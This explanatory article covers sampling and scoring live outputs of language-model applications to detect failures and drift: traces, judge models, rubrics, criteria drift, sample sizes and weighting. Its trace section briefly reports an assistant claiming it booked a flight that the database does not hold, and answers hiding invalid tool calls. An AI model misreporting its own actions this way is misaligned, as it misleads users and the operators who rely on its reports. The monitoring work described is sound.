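# Scoring samples of live language-model outputs to detect anomalies and drift

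## How live outputs are sampled and scored

Operators can monitor a language-model application after its release by sampling and scoring its live outputs. They take a set of real requests and answers from the running system (a live sample), score each answer for quality, and track the scores over time to detect drops in quality. The scorer is often a second language model (the judge) that applies written criteria (the rubric).

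Sampling and scoring live outputs is meant to catch bad answers that standard software monitoring misses. Latency, availability and error counts measure whether a response arrived and how quickly, but not whether it is correct. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, describes systems that stay available and return technically valid responses while the relevance or safety of those responses declines.

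*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024, which give a rough idea of how often services return invalid output without an error. This was the main symptom in 14.5% of the severe incidents studied in depth (10.7% were low-quality answers and 3.8% were faulty content filters). Across generative-AI incidents of all severities, people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3%, compared with 13.7% for other cloud services. That gap may have narrowed since, because the period is early and 45.9% of the generative-AI services were still in development or preview. But monitors that only count failed calls still miss fluent wrong answers. One monitor in the study, for example, raised an alert when more than 4% of calls failed within an hour. The records also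 omit faults that nobody noticed.

Some of these faults come from ordinary cost-cutting. In *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, Vinay (2025) lists shortened inputs, fallback to weaker models and aggressive reuse of stored answers as changes that lower correctness without triggering an alert. Vinay expects users to notice the decline well before monitoring detects it. This is an argument, not a measurement, but it fits the Microsoft figures.

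### Curated test sets and live samples

The older safeguard is the curated test set, a fixed collection of inputs that developers choose in advance and run before a release or on a schedule. hamel.dev's *How are evaluations used differently in CI/CD vs. monitoring production?* (2025), a practitioner's guide, describes test sets that often have 100 or more examples and cover core features, past bugs and known edge cases. (CI/CD is the automatic testing and release of each code change.) *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) suggests 50 to 200 cases, few enough to run on every change. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, advises teams to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures, each with a reference solution. Because developers know each input in advance, they can write down what a correct answer contains.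 They can also repeat the tests, and a failed test doesn't harm customers.

Pre-release tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that these tests take place mostly in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use. The same model may also respond differently to the same input, so a request that went well in the test can go badly a week later.

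A live sample includes the unforeseen requests, and if the operator draws it at random, they appear in roughly their true proportions. However, nobody has written the correct answers. Rao and colleagues report a common complaint that labels for live data arrive late, are expensive or never arrive. The operator therefore needs a reference-free score, which doesn't require a known correct answer. Live sampling is also reactive, as Anthropic notes, because a problem reaches users before anyone can score it.

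Practitioners treat testing and live scoring as complements. Commey suggests logging the same checks in both, so that a gap between test results and live results serves as a warning. This works for checks on format or the presence of citations, but not for comparisons with an expected answer, because live traffic doesn't come with one.

### An online shop's assistant

An imaginary online shop has an assistant that handles 100,000 conversations a day about orders, deliveries and refunds. The shop scores 1% of them. Normally, 5% of conversations fail, meaning that the assistant gave wrong information, left the problem unsolved or broke one of the shop's rules. An ordinary day's sample of 1,000 conversations therefore contains about 50 failures, though the number varies by chance, out of about 5,000 in the whole traffic. The sample can be used to estimate how common failures are, but it misses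 nearly all the individual failures.

### From trace to test case

Scoring begins with the trace, the full record of one interaction: the messages, the retrieved documents, the tool calls (the assistant's requests to other software, such as the order database) and the outputs. The final answer alone is not enough. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome; for example, a booking assistant may write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. Naveed and colleagues observe that a satisfactory final answer can also hide invalid tool calls or a half-finished task. The shop should store the relevant order and payment records with each conversation, along with the versions of the model and the prompt. Without the versions, it cannot later tie a change in the score to a change in the software.

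Next the shop selects its sample. The simplest rule gives every conversation the same 1-in-100 chance of selection, so that the failure rate in the sample estimates the rate across all conversations. Reading only the conversations that drew complaints would find more failures per hour, but complaints are sparse and tend to involve severe cases, so their failure rate would be a poor estimate of the rate for other customers.

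Before anyone reads or scores the traces, the operator removes personal data such as names, addresses and card numbers. Software can do much of this, but not all. Rao and colleagues cite work on real chatbot conversations in which detectors of personal information mostly missed sensitive content such as sexually explicit storytelling. They also note that timestamps and details of activity can identify a user even when the name is gone. Some operators are forbidden to access queries, answers and source documents, and *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) presents a method for this situation. The method measures how far proxy descriptions of the traffic diverge, along several dimensions, from those of a test set. This can reveal that the requests have changed, but the operator needs another signal, such as user feedback, to tell whether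 the answers are good.

Three kinds of grader can then score a trace. Code checks are fast and repeatable, and they suit definite conditions, such as whether the assistant verified the customer's identity before a refund or whether the refund stayed under a limit. They tend to reject valid answers that take an unexpected form. A judge can score free text, but its verdicts can vary from run to run and it makes errors, so people have to check it. Human reviewers set the standard but are slow and expensive. Commey gives approximate costs per 1,000 outputs of $0.01 for exact matching, $10 to $50 for a judge and over $1,000 for people. For the shop, these are daily costs. Judges can cost less than this. Prices measured in *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) for short inputs of about 600 tokens (word fragments) come to $1.56 per 1,000 calls to a strong judge. It is reasonable to run code checks and a judge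 on all 1,000 conversations and have people read a small part. In Commey's example, also an imaginary shop assistant, support team leads review 200 cases a week.

Some checks written for tests have to be made conditional before they can score live traffic. Anthropic sketches a test of an agent handling a refund. Code confirms that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded at most $100 and finished within ten turns, a judge assesses whether the reply rests on the retrieved policy, and a database lookup confirms that the refund went through. The last check makes sense only because the test's author has decided that this customer should get a refund. Nobody has decided that in a live conversation, so the check should instead confirm that if the assistant wrote that it had issued a refund, the payment records show one.

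The scores are then averaged over the whole sample and within each stratum, a subgroup of the traffic such as one topic or one language. Suppose delivery questions make up a quarter of the shop's traffic and fail 11% of the time, while everything else fails 3% of the time, which gives the overall rate of 5%. Refund conversations are 5% of the traffic, or about 50 in the daily sample. If a bad update raises their failure rate from 3% to 23%, the overall rate rises only from 5% to 6%, which is easy to mistake for chance. Within the refund stratum, sampled failures rise from one or two a day to eleven or twelve.

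Li observed this effect in an experiment on partly synthetic data, in which a cheap judge could not detect a mild decline in one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the decline, even when a strong judge scored 10%, 20% or 30% of the items, but one that tracked each topic separately detected it at the same sampling rates.

A count of failures is hard to interpret without a baseline, the normal level and variation of scores against which a team compares new ones. Participants in the workshops behind the report by Rao and colleagues said the field still lacks baselines and thresholds for how large a deviation should trigger a review. One workable method, from Li, is to take the strong judge's mean score for each stratum over a period when the system was healthy and set the threshold 0.05 below it, on a scale from 0 to 1, to allow for noise in the estimate. hamel.dev recommends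 computing a confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the sample, and investigating when its lower bound crosses a threshold.

When the scores cross the alert threshold, software notifies people, who take over from there. Naveed and colleagues divide monitoring into six stages (define, observe, detect, notify, analyze, respond) and find that detection and alerting are largely automatic, while choosing what to measure and searching for causes still depend heavily on people. The shop's engineers start by reading the failed traces, since the grader may have rejected sound answers. If the failures are real, they look for a cause and may return to an earlier version.

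In the last step, someone takes representative failures, writes down what the assistant should have done, and adds them to the curated test set. The next release then has to pass tests that include these previously unforeseen requests.

### Scoring after delivery, and blocking before it

Scoring outputs after delivery doesn't stop a bad answer from reaching the user. A guardrail can, because it is a filter that checks an output before the user sees it and can withhold or replace it. hamel.dev's *What’s the difference between guardrails & evaluators?* describes guardrails as fast and simple, typically with a few milliseconds to run, and aimed at clear-cut failures such as leaked personal data or malformed code. Scoring after delivery can take longer and assess qualities that are harder to judge, such as factual correctness.

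An after-the-fact scorer can sometimes also serve as a filter. According to hamel.dev's *Can my evaluators also be used to automatically fix or correct outputs*, this depends on its speed, cost and error rate. The error rate is the easiest of these to underrate. A judge that wrongly fails 3% of sound answers is tolerable on a sample, where reviewers can estimate the error and allow for it. If the same judge filtered all of the shop's traffic, it would block about 2,850 good answers a day.

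### Anomalies and drift

An anomaly is an output, or a group of outputs, that departs from what the baseline predicts, such as the assistant promising a customer a free laptop. One such conversation barely changes the failure rate, and a 1% random sample would miss it 99 times out of 100. Drift is a change in the average, such as a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 7%. Each failed conversation may look like the failures of any other week, so the change shows only in how many there are. Random sampling is far better suited to detecting drift than anomalies, so an operator who fears rare disasters also needs guardrails or checks on every conversation.

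Drift, a lasting change, can come from the requests or from the system. If delivery questions grow from a quarter of the shop's traffic to half before Christmas, for example, the overall failure rate climbs from 5% to 7%, even though the assistant handles each kind of question as well as before. The system can change through a new prompt, a fault in document retrieval or an update by the model's provider. Commey warns that provider updates do not always come with a new version number.

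The judge's scoring may change too. The judge is usually a model that the operator accesses over a network but does not control, so an unannounced update can change the scores while the product stays the same. Li notes that a team that misdiagnoses the change may withdraw a product that still works well, or blame the judge for a real decline. *PromptOps* (2026) uses "judge drift" more broadly, for any loss of agreement between a fixed judge and the human standard it should apply, which can happen when the cases it scores change.

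There is less evidence that such monitoring works than its popularity suggests. Of the 78 sources in the review by Naveed and colleagues that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 report no formal evaluation, 24 report an offline or controlled evaluation, and nine report one in live production. The existing evidence comes from practitioner studies, statistical theory, controlled tests, observation of deployed systems and incident reports. Theory gives the false-alarm rate of a rule under stated assumptions, controlled tests measure a judge's errors on labelled outputs, and the other three record what happened, or what people say happened, in systems with real users.

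## Defining a score for requests that cannot be listed in advance

Every test needs a rule that separates right output from wrong output. Software testers call this rule the oracle, and the difficulty of finding a reliable one the oracle problem. Mughal and Bilal (2026) illustrate the problem in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, a review of 83 studies, with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. If the function returns "no" for 1900, anyone who knows the calendar can mark the answer correct, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. For most real programs, nobody knows the right answers in advance, and finding them by hand takes a lot of work.

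A curated test set avoids this problem one request at a time, but a score for live traffic has to work on requests that nobody has read. Suppose a customer of the online shop writes that the tracking page shows her parcel as delivered, that neither she nor her neighbour has it, and that she wants her money back before she flies on Friday. The assistant could open an inquiry with the courier, send a replacement or pass the case to an employee, and any of these might be acceptable. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) makes the general point that one request to an agent can have several equally acceptable answers, and that the context or the user's role may decide which ones are acceptable.

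Let C(x) be the set of acceptable answers to a request x. A test author can describe C(x) for each request in a curated set, but nobody can describe it for every request that customers might send. An operator can instead write a looser rule that accepts a larger set A(x), which contains all of C(x) and some bad answers. Any answer outside A(x) is then wrong, but an answer inside it may be right or wrong. In practice, many rules also reject a few good answers, so failed answers still need review.

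Mughal and Bilal suggest asking what one could cite to defend any given verdict. It might be a written policy, an earlier version of the program, a person's decision or only what the judge learned in training. Just over half of the studies they reviewed reach a verdict without a written specification. Those studies use language models to test ordinary software, but the question applies equally to a judge that scores a shop assistant.

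### Conditions that every answer must meet

The simplest partial oracle is an assertion, a condition that every output must satisfy. The shop can require that each reply be in a format the website can display, that each price match the price database, and that any order number belong to the customer in the conversation. Code can check these conditions on all 100,000 daily conversations, and the shop can justify a failed check by pointing to the database.

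Vague aims can be broken down into such conditions. Commey defines "helpful" as a response within five seconds, with concrete next steps and no jargon. For "accurate", Commey requires that dates and numbers match the source material and that the system decline to answer when its sources are insufficient. Code can measure the response time, but a judge model or a person has to identify jargon and concrete next steps.

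Assertions check only the conditions they state, so they can miss a reply that gives the correct price for a jacket the customer didn't ask about. The assistant can also satisfy every condition on the shop's list by telling the customer with the missing parcel that it is unable to help.

The technique predates today's assistants. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) adapted program assertions to machine-learning systems whose live data had no labels. A model assertion is a function that reads a model's inputs and outputs and returns a severity score, where zero means the assertion abstains, not that the output passed. One assertion fired when a detected car flickered in and out of a video, and another when a self-driving car's camera and laser sensor disagreed about an object. A third fired when a heart-rhythm classifier changed its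 diagnosis and changed it back within 30 seconds, because medical guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal to detect the condition.

Each assertion took at most 60 lines of code. For each one, the researchers inspected a sample of 50 flagged cases by hand and found a real model error in 88% to 100% of them. In the video task, the model was highly confident in some of these errors, so a monitor that looked only for low confidence would have missed them. However, the researchers measured how often an alarm was right, not how many errors raised no alarm. If the shop's price check catches ten of the 50 failures in a daily sample and never flags a sound answer, every alarm is correct but 40 failures still pass.

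### Relations between answers

Comparing a system's outputs with each other can reveal an error even when nobody knows the right answer. The comparison needs a rule for how the outputs should relate, which testers call a metamorphic relation. For language models, Commey recommends the rule that requests with the same meaning should get consistent answers. The shop could take a sampled question such as "Can I return sale shoes?", have a model rephrase it as "Do you take back discounted footwear?", and send both to a copy of the assistant. If one reply is yes and the other no, at least one is wrong, whatever the shop's policy is.

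The comparison should cover the decision, the date or the amount and ignore the wording, which varies between sound answers. The copy also needs the order records as they stood when the customer wrote, and it must not be able to issue real refunds.

This method cannot detect an error that the assistant makes consistently. If the assistant always gives the return period as 14 days when it is 30, both versions of the question get the same wrong answer. Asking a different model helps only to the extent that the two models make independent errors. Mughal and Bilal rank such references from most to least independent: a separately developed program, a comparison among existing programs, and agreement among several programs written by the same model. Yesterday's version of the assistant can also serve as a reference, but it exposes only changes, so any fault it already had counts as correct.

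### Support in the retrieved documents

Many assistants look up documents before they answer, and a judge can check whether those documents support each factual statement in the reply. When the shop's assistant writes that a customer has 14 days to return a sale item, the judge looks for that rule in the policy page the assistant retrieved. This suits live traffic well because each trace already contains the retrieved documents, so nobody has to write a reference answer in advance.

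The check tests agreement with a document, so it passes a faithful summary of last year's returns policy. It also passes an accurate paragraph about returns when the customer asked about an exchange, and it fails a correct statement that the assistant made without a source. Commey therefore recommends scoring retrieval separately from the written answer. The shop would first test whether the search found the current policy, then whether the reply followed it.

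The judge also has to see the right evidence. *RubricCraft* (2026) treats the evidence shown to the judge as a source of grading error separate from faults in the judge or the rubric. For refunds, the evidence includes the payment records stored with the trace.

### General rubrics and rubrics for one request

A general rubric applies the same criteria to every answer: relevance, correctness, completeness, clarity and politeness. It works for any request, including the one about the missing parcel, but it doesn't define what is correct in this shop. Mughal and Bilal point out that a judge is only a mechanism for reaching a verdict, and that the verdict's authority has to come from somewhere else. Without the shop's rules in its instructions, the judge relies on what it learned in training about shops in general. It may then pass an answer that politely and plausibly promises a refund this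 shop never gives.

A rubric written for a single request can be much more exact. For the missing parcel, it could require the assistant to check the courier's record, explain how to file a claim, give a realistic date, and not promise a refund before the inquiry ends. Test designers already write such rubrics. *RubricCraft* lists BiGGen Bench, which has separate criteria for each item, and HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by physicians.

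Experts can write criteria for a fixed test set once. The shop's daily sample would need 1,000 new rubrics a day, so a model would have to write most of them. Those rubrics may leave out the shop's rules, or they may rest on the same misreading of a request as the assistant's answer, in which case the wrong answer scores well. Scores also become harder to compare over time, because stricter rubrics on Thursday would lower the scores even if the assistant had not changed.

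An exact rubric is useful only if the judge follows it, and an experiment in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives reason to doubt that it will. The researchers reversed the meaning of the criterion in 1,000 HealthBench conversations, keeping each conversation and answer fixed. A judge that applied the criterion would reverse its verdict every time, but Gemma and LLaMA, two families of open models, did so in only 16.8% and 32.2% of pairs, respectively. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, though the researchers checked the pairs by hand. Stronger judges may do better. The shop can run the same test on its own judge before it pays for request-specific rubrics.

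### Customers' reactions

Unlike other graders, customers know what they wanted. Teams can use their ratings, complaints and repeated questions to score outputs without a reference answer. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, 17 of whom collected user feedback. Several interviewees doubted the value of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. One, who worked on legal research, said that such a signal cannot show which of many specific failures occurred. Some teams add a menu of likely reasons for dissatisfaction so that users can at least indicate the type of failure.

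A reaction also measures satisfaction, not correctness. A customer of the shop may be delighted by a promised refund that the rules forbid, or furious at a correct refusal. One interviewee described users thinking aloud while they tried a voice assistant. The assistant did something only roughly related to the request, which the engineers saw as a bug, but the user was pleased.

This can affect careful readers too. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people assessed chatbot answers over several rounds. They found answers that listed several references more credible, and they tended to judge by the number of sources more than by whether the sources were genuine or relevant.

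Some reactions come too late to be useful for monitoring. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes AI insurance agents whose mistakes are discovered only through financial losses or delays in patients' approvals.

### Criteria that change during grading

All of these methods depend on somebody deciding what counts as a failure. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Validates the Validators?* that people often cannot decide this before looking at outputs. They gave nine practitioners a tool called EvalGen, which proposes criteria and writes several code checks or judge prompts for each. The user grades some outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that agree best with those grades. In the standard task, a model had to extract up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets and describe them. Participants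 had up to 40 minutes.

Participants discovered the criteria they needed for grading as they graded, which the researchers named criteria drift. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said. Five of the nine wanted to add a criterion after they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two people, for instance, began by failing any output in which an extracted entity was not a proper noun, but after reading more outputs they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Participants also differed on how to handle hashtags. One wanted the model to ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted it to extract Nike without the symbol. Both received the same code check for the symbol, which matched only the second person's intention.

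Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to what the model produced. This is plausible, but a study of nine people in sessions of about an hour cannot confirm it. The participants were experienced developers who had volunteered, most worked on somebody else's task, and the study did not extend to deployment. It shows that criteria drift happens, but it cannot show how common it is or whether a team that has graded its own product for six months still changes its criteria.

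Later work supports parts of the finding. Assessors in *Plausibility as Failure* confused the criteria they were given and reinterpreted them between rounds. They became more familiar with the criteria without necessarily becoming more accurate. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, a tool that also derives criteria from outputs but requires numerical scores. Users have to compare groups of outputs to find what those with the same score have in common and how they differ from those with another score. The resulting rules must also cover every input, which is harder when the inputs are more diverse.

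In monitoring results, a change in scoring criteria can look the same as a change in quality. Suppose the shop's reviewers notice in March that the assistant often says a refund will arrive "soon", and decide that a reply without a date is a failure. The measured failure rate might rise from 5% to 8% even though the assistant behaves as it did in February. The shop should therefore record when each criterion changed and rescore some of February's traces under the new rule before comparing the two months.

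Reviewers' standards can also shift without any change in the written rule. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) describes a way to measure this. People rated research ideas in two waves, with the same control ideas in both. The researchers then subtracted the change in each person's control ratings from that person's later ratings. The shop could do the same by mixing a few old conversations into each week's review.

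### How teams score outputs in practice

Pan and colleagues studied agents in use between April and November 2025. They conducted 20 case studies through interviews and received 306 survey responses, of which 86 described systems in production or in a pilot. Of the 31 respondents who answered the question about evaluation methods, which allowed several choices, 74% relied on people to check outputs, 52% used a judge and 42% used rules. In the case studies, 75% of the teams had no curated test set with expected outputs and relied on user feedback, production monitoring and comparisons of versions on live users.

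Every team in the case studies that used a judge also used human reviewers. Pan and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the judge rates its confidence in each response. Experts then read the low-confidence responses and a random share of the high-confidence ones, because the judge can be wrong even when its confidence is high.

Interviews that van der Maden and colleagues conducted from February to May 2025 suggest that practice is less formal. Twelve of the 19 participants began with "vibe checks", unstructured trials judged by feel, and 15 consulted subject experts. Fourteen turned loose impressions into explicit criteria, for example by defining "useful" as "saves money or improves quality". Only three used a judge. Van der Maden and colleagues also summarise an earlier study at Microsoft by Nahar and colleagues, which drew on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses. Teams there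 spent 76.6% of their evaluation effort on manual testing, and 46.5% reported choosing metrics ad hoc.

The share using a judge is about half in one study and less than a sixth in the other, although both date from 2025. The studies recruited different people and asked them different questions, and neither drew a random sample. Pan and colleagues found participants largely through their own professional networks and at events for agent developers, and they advise against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common a practice is. With 31 answers, even a random sample would leave the 74% uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way. The 74% also includes experts who approve each of an agent's suggestions before anything happens, rather than scoring a sample afterwards. Models and tools have changed a great deal since 2025, so the use of judges may have changed too.

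Larger surveys would narrow these margins but would not show which method catches more failures, because respondents can report using a judge without knowing what it misses. The review by Naveed and colleagues has the same problem, since 46 of its 50 sources on generative AI are gray literature (material outside academic journals and conferences) and 33 are tool websites. These sources are good evidence of what products offer but weak evidence that the scores are right.

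### General metrics or criteria from one's own traces

Practitioners disagree about where criteria should come from. Some start with general-purpose metrics such as relevance, faithfulness to sources and toxicity, which many tools supply. Others use error analysis, which means reading their own traces, naming the failures they find and writing a check for each. hamel.dev represents this second approach.

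General metrics can be used on the day of release, before there are any traces to read. Their definitions stay the same across products and versions, so the shop can compare this year's assistant with last year's. A broad question such as "Does this answer the request?" can also catch new failures that checks for known failures would miss.

The best argument for fixing criteria in advance is that they are not then adjusted to fit the system. Two participants in Shankar and colleagues' study relaxed their proper-noun rule after they saw what the model produced. They may have been right to, but a team can come to accept a common fault in the same way. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites experiments that show a similar problem in software testing. Models wrote tests by reading existing code, and the tests tended to record what the code did rather than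 what its developers intended. So when the code was faulty, the share of faults the tests detected fell from 25% to about 14%.

The first argument for drawing criteria from a team's own traces is that they are relevant to its product. Participants in van der Maden and colleagues' interviews called standard benchmarks "bordering on useless" for their products. Naveed and colleagues found 13 sources that report difficulty adapting general monitors to a particular setting, and only six that address it. Specific criteria also make it easier for engineers to see what to repair. If the relevance score falls from 0.82 to 0.78, they have to search for the reason, but if a criterion shows that the assistant has begun to quote the returns policy for the wrong country, they know where to look. Van der Maden and colleagues report that teams often could not act on the evaluation data they collected because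 they could not tell whether the prompt, the document search or the model was at fault.

A change that sounds like an improvement can damage one task. In an experiment by Commey, adding general-purpose rules to the user prompt of a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, cut the number of cases that passed a suite of citation and content checks from 26 of 30 to 9 of 30. In the same study, stricter instructions about output format improved results on a data-extraction task. Checks written for each task revealed both effects, which an average over several tasks could have hidden.

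Shankar and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. They labelled 100 product descriptions written by a model, 49 of them bad, and compared EvalGen, which used criteria that people had chosen, with a fully automatic system. EvalGen caught 73% of the bad descriptions with four checks, while the automatic system caught 49% with nine. On 84 summaries of medical calls, both systems caught 33% of the bad ones. The researchers graded the outputs and chose the criteria themselves, which may have favoured EvalGen. The experiment did not test general metrics, because the automatic system also derived its criteria from the task's prompt.

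The better checks were still not good enough to run unattended. On the product descriptions, both systems wrongly failed 39% of the good outputs. At those rates, EvalGen's checks would flag about 37 of the 50 real failures in the shop's daily sample, along with about 370 good answers.

A fair test would apply both kinds of criteria to the same live sample, have people label all of it, and count the failures that each kind missed. Without such a test, the evidence modestly favours specific criteria as the main score, because they include rules that a general judge lacks and lead more directly to fixes. A few general questions with fixed wording are still worth keeping, both to catch failures that nobody has named yet and to provide a comparison that stays the same when the specific criteria change.

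The shop can also write some of its specific criteria without using traces. One of van der Maden and colleagues' interviewees starts from the events that must not happen, works out the hazards that could lead to them and turns those hazards into requirements, each with its own test. For the shop, such an event might be a refund paid to a stranger, and it can write the criterion before the assistant ever makes that mistake. Similarly, a reviewer who wants to relax a rule after reading traces should be able to point to a shop policy that allows the answer, because the assistant's habit of giving it is not a reason to allow it.

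## Choosing which outputs to score, and how many

The shop scores 1,000 conversations a day, but whether that is enough depends on the purpose. Finding a previously unseen failure requires a different sample than detecting an increase in a known one.

### The chance of seeing a rare failure

If a failure occurs in a fraction p of conversations, a random sample of n conversations has probability (1 − p)^n of containing no cases of it. The probability of at least one case is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

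A failure that occurs once in 1,000 conversations has a 63% chance of appearing in the shop's daily sample. One that occurs once in 10,000 has less than a 10% chance, although it affects ten customers a day. The shop would need about a month of samples for a 95% chance of catching it.

Finding no failures in a sample therefore proves little. If the failure rate is p, the chance of finding none in n conversations is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% upper limit on p of about 3/n. If the shop finds no failures in 1,000 conversations, it can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 0.3%, or 300 conversations a day. If it finds none for a week, the limit falls to about 43 a day. Both limits assume that the judge detects every failure, and they double if it detects only half.

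Some failures are too rare to detect in a live sample of practical size. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that a one-in-a-million failure happens about once a day in a system with a million daily queries. To estimate such rates in the laboratory, they alter a model so that it fails more often, sample its outputs, and weight each output by how likely the original model was to produce it. This method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, it requires access to the model's internals, and it estimates the failure rate for a chosen query, not for live traffic.

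A sample can also measure a failure rate accurately and still miss many of the requests that cause failures. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, gave a small model 5,694 test prompts five times each, then 150 times each in a separate run. The share of unsafe replies was nearly the same in both runs (7.50% and 7.54%), but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe reply rose from 771 to 1,554.

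### The number needed to detect a change

To detect drift, the shop compares the failure rates in two windows of time. The number of scored outputs it needs in each window is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the old rate and p₂ the new one. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change. The bracket measures how much the two samples vary by chance. For a rise from 5% to 6%, the bracket is 0.1039 and the squared difference is 0.0001, so n is about 8,200.

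| Rise in failure rate | Scored outputs per window | Time for the shop to collect one window |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 6% | 8,200 | 8 days |
| 5% to 7% | 2,200 | 2 days |
| 5% to 10% | 430 | 10 hours |
| 5% to 13% | 200 | 5 hours |

If the shop compares the new window with a much longer baseline, it needs only about half as many outputs from the new window. The formula assumes one planned comparison, so a team that checks every day will have more false alarms.

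Precision depends on the number of outputs scored, so the formula does not include the share of traffic that the shop samples. A smaller shop with 1,000 conversations a day that also scored 1% of them would need more than two years to fill a window of 8,200.

With stratification, the shop could detect the bad update from the earlier example within a day, rather than the more than a week it would take using the overall failure rate. The update raised the refund failure rate by 20 percentage points. Detecting an increase that large takes about 40 scored refund conversations per window, and the daily sample already contains 50.

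### Keeping traces whole

The shop should select whole conversations. Monitoring software records an agent's run as a tree of steps, such as model calls and tool calls. Sentry, which sells such software, explains in *Sample AI traces at 100% without sampling everything* that its tools decide whether to record a run when the first request arrives. Every later step inherits that decision, so the run is recorded either in full or not at all.

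Keeping or dropping each run as a whole is the right behaviour for scoring. If the shop kept each step independently with a 10% chance, a ten-step run would almost never be kept whole. A judge might see the message that promised a refund without the payment call that should have followed. Long runs would also contribute more steps to the sample than short ones, and some runs are long because something went wrong.

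OpenTelemetry's *Sampling*, a guide from an open-source standards project, describes how to keep traces whole by using each trace's ID to decide whether to sample it. When each customer message creates a separate trace, the shop should use the conversation's ID instead.

Deciding at the start whether to keep a run takes little computation, but the decision can't depend on how the run ends. Software that waits until the run is complete can keep, for example, every run with an error. OpenTelemetry warns that in large systems this can take dozens or hundreds of machines. Selecting runs by their errors also misses fluent wrong answers, which produce no error.

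The shop can avoid the choice by recording every conversation and sampling only for scoring. OpenTelemetry says sampling may not be worthwhile below tens of small traces per second, and the shop has about one conversation per second. MLflow's *Sampling Strategies for Distributed Systems Observability* recommends recording all model and agent calls. Sentry estimates that a typical agent run costs $0.02 to $0.15 in model calls and a fraction of a cent to record. Sentry profits from this advice, but the shop can check the ratio against its own bills.

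### Uniform and stratified samples

A uniform sample gives every conversation the same chance of selection, so a sample of repetitive traffic is also repetitive. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes how a company built a benchmark from about 100,000 monthly queries, many of which came from a few templates. Uniform sampling preserved the mix of requests but included many near-duplicates, while methods that favoured variety distorted the mix. Near-duplicates waste effort in a curated test set, but they belong in a live sample because a fault in the answer to a common question harms many customers.

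A stratified sample fixes how many conversations to score in each stratum. To estimate the overall failure rate, the shop multiplies each stratum's failure rate by its share of all traffic and adds the results. To detect a rise in the refund failure rate from 3% to 8%, the shop needs about 320 scored refund conversations per window, which takes more than six days at the usual 50 a day. If it scores 300 refund conversations and 700 others each day, it needs little more than one day. Refunds still have a weight of only 5% in the overall rate, and the margin of error on that rate widens from about 1.4 to 1.6 percentage points.

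If the aim is instead to estimate the overall rate as precisely as possible, the best method is Neyman allocation, which scores each stratum in proportion to its size times its standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), where p is its failure rate. Delivery questions, with a quarter of the traffic and an 11% failure rate, would receive 38% of the scores. The gain is small, since scoring 1,000 conversations this way is about as precise as scoring 1,120 chosen uniformly.

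Better strata can further reduce the number of labels needed. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a small model answer each test question ten times. They grouped questions by how much the answers differed in meaning, and used the agreement among answers to decide how many questions to label in each group. On four benchmarks, this method matched the precision of uniform sampling with 15% to 28% fewer labels. All the questions had checkable answers, so the savings may not carry over to open-ended conversations. The shop would also have to pay for ten extra replies to every conversation it wanted to classify.

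### Weighting by risk

Risk-weighted sampling gives suspicious conversations a higher chance of selection. Let πᵢ be the chance of selecting conversation i, and let yᵢ be 1 if it failed and 0 otherwise. To estimate the failure rate, the shop adds up yᵢ/πᵢ over the scored conversations and divides by N, the number of all conversations. Conversation i contributes yᵢ/πᵢ with probability πᵢ and nothing otherwise, so its expected contribution is πᵢ × yᵢ/πᵢ = yᵢ. The expected total is therefore the true number of failures for any selection probabilities above zero.

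Suppose 10,000 of the day's 100,000 conversations look suspicious because the customer repeated a question. Of these, 3,000 failed, and 2,000 of the other 90,000 also failed, so the true failure rate is 5%. The shop scores 500 conversations from each group and finds about 150 failures in the first and 11 in the second. The unweighted failure rate in the sample is 16%. Weighting each failure in the suspicious group by 20 and each failure in the other group by 180 gives an estimate of about 5,000 failures, or 5%. The shop also gets about 160 failures to study, compared with about 50 from a uniform sample of 1,000.

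If the shop scored only suspicious conversations, it would report a 30% failure rate. Weighting could not correct this, because the other conversations would have no chance of being selected. Failures among them could double without changing the reported rate.

Extreme weights also make estimates noisy. If the shop scored 980 suspicious conversations and only 20 others, each of those 20 would represent 4,500 conversations, and one failure among the 20 would raise the estimate by 4.5 percentage points. The estimate would still be correct on average, but any single day's figure would vary too much to be of much use.

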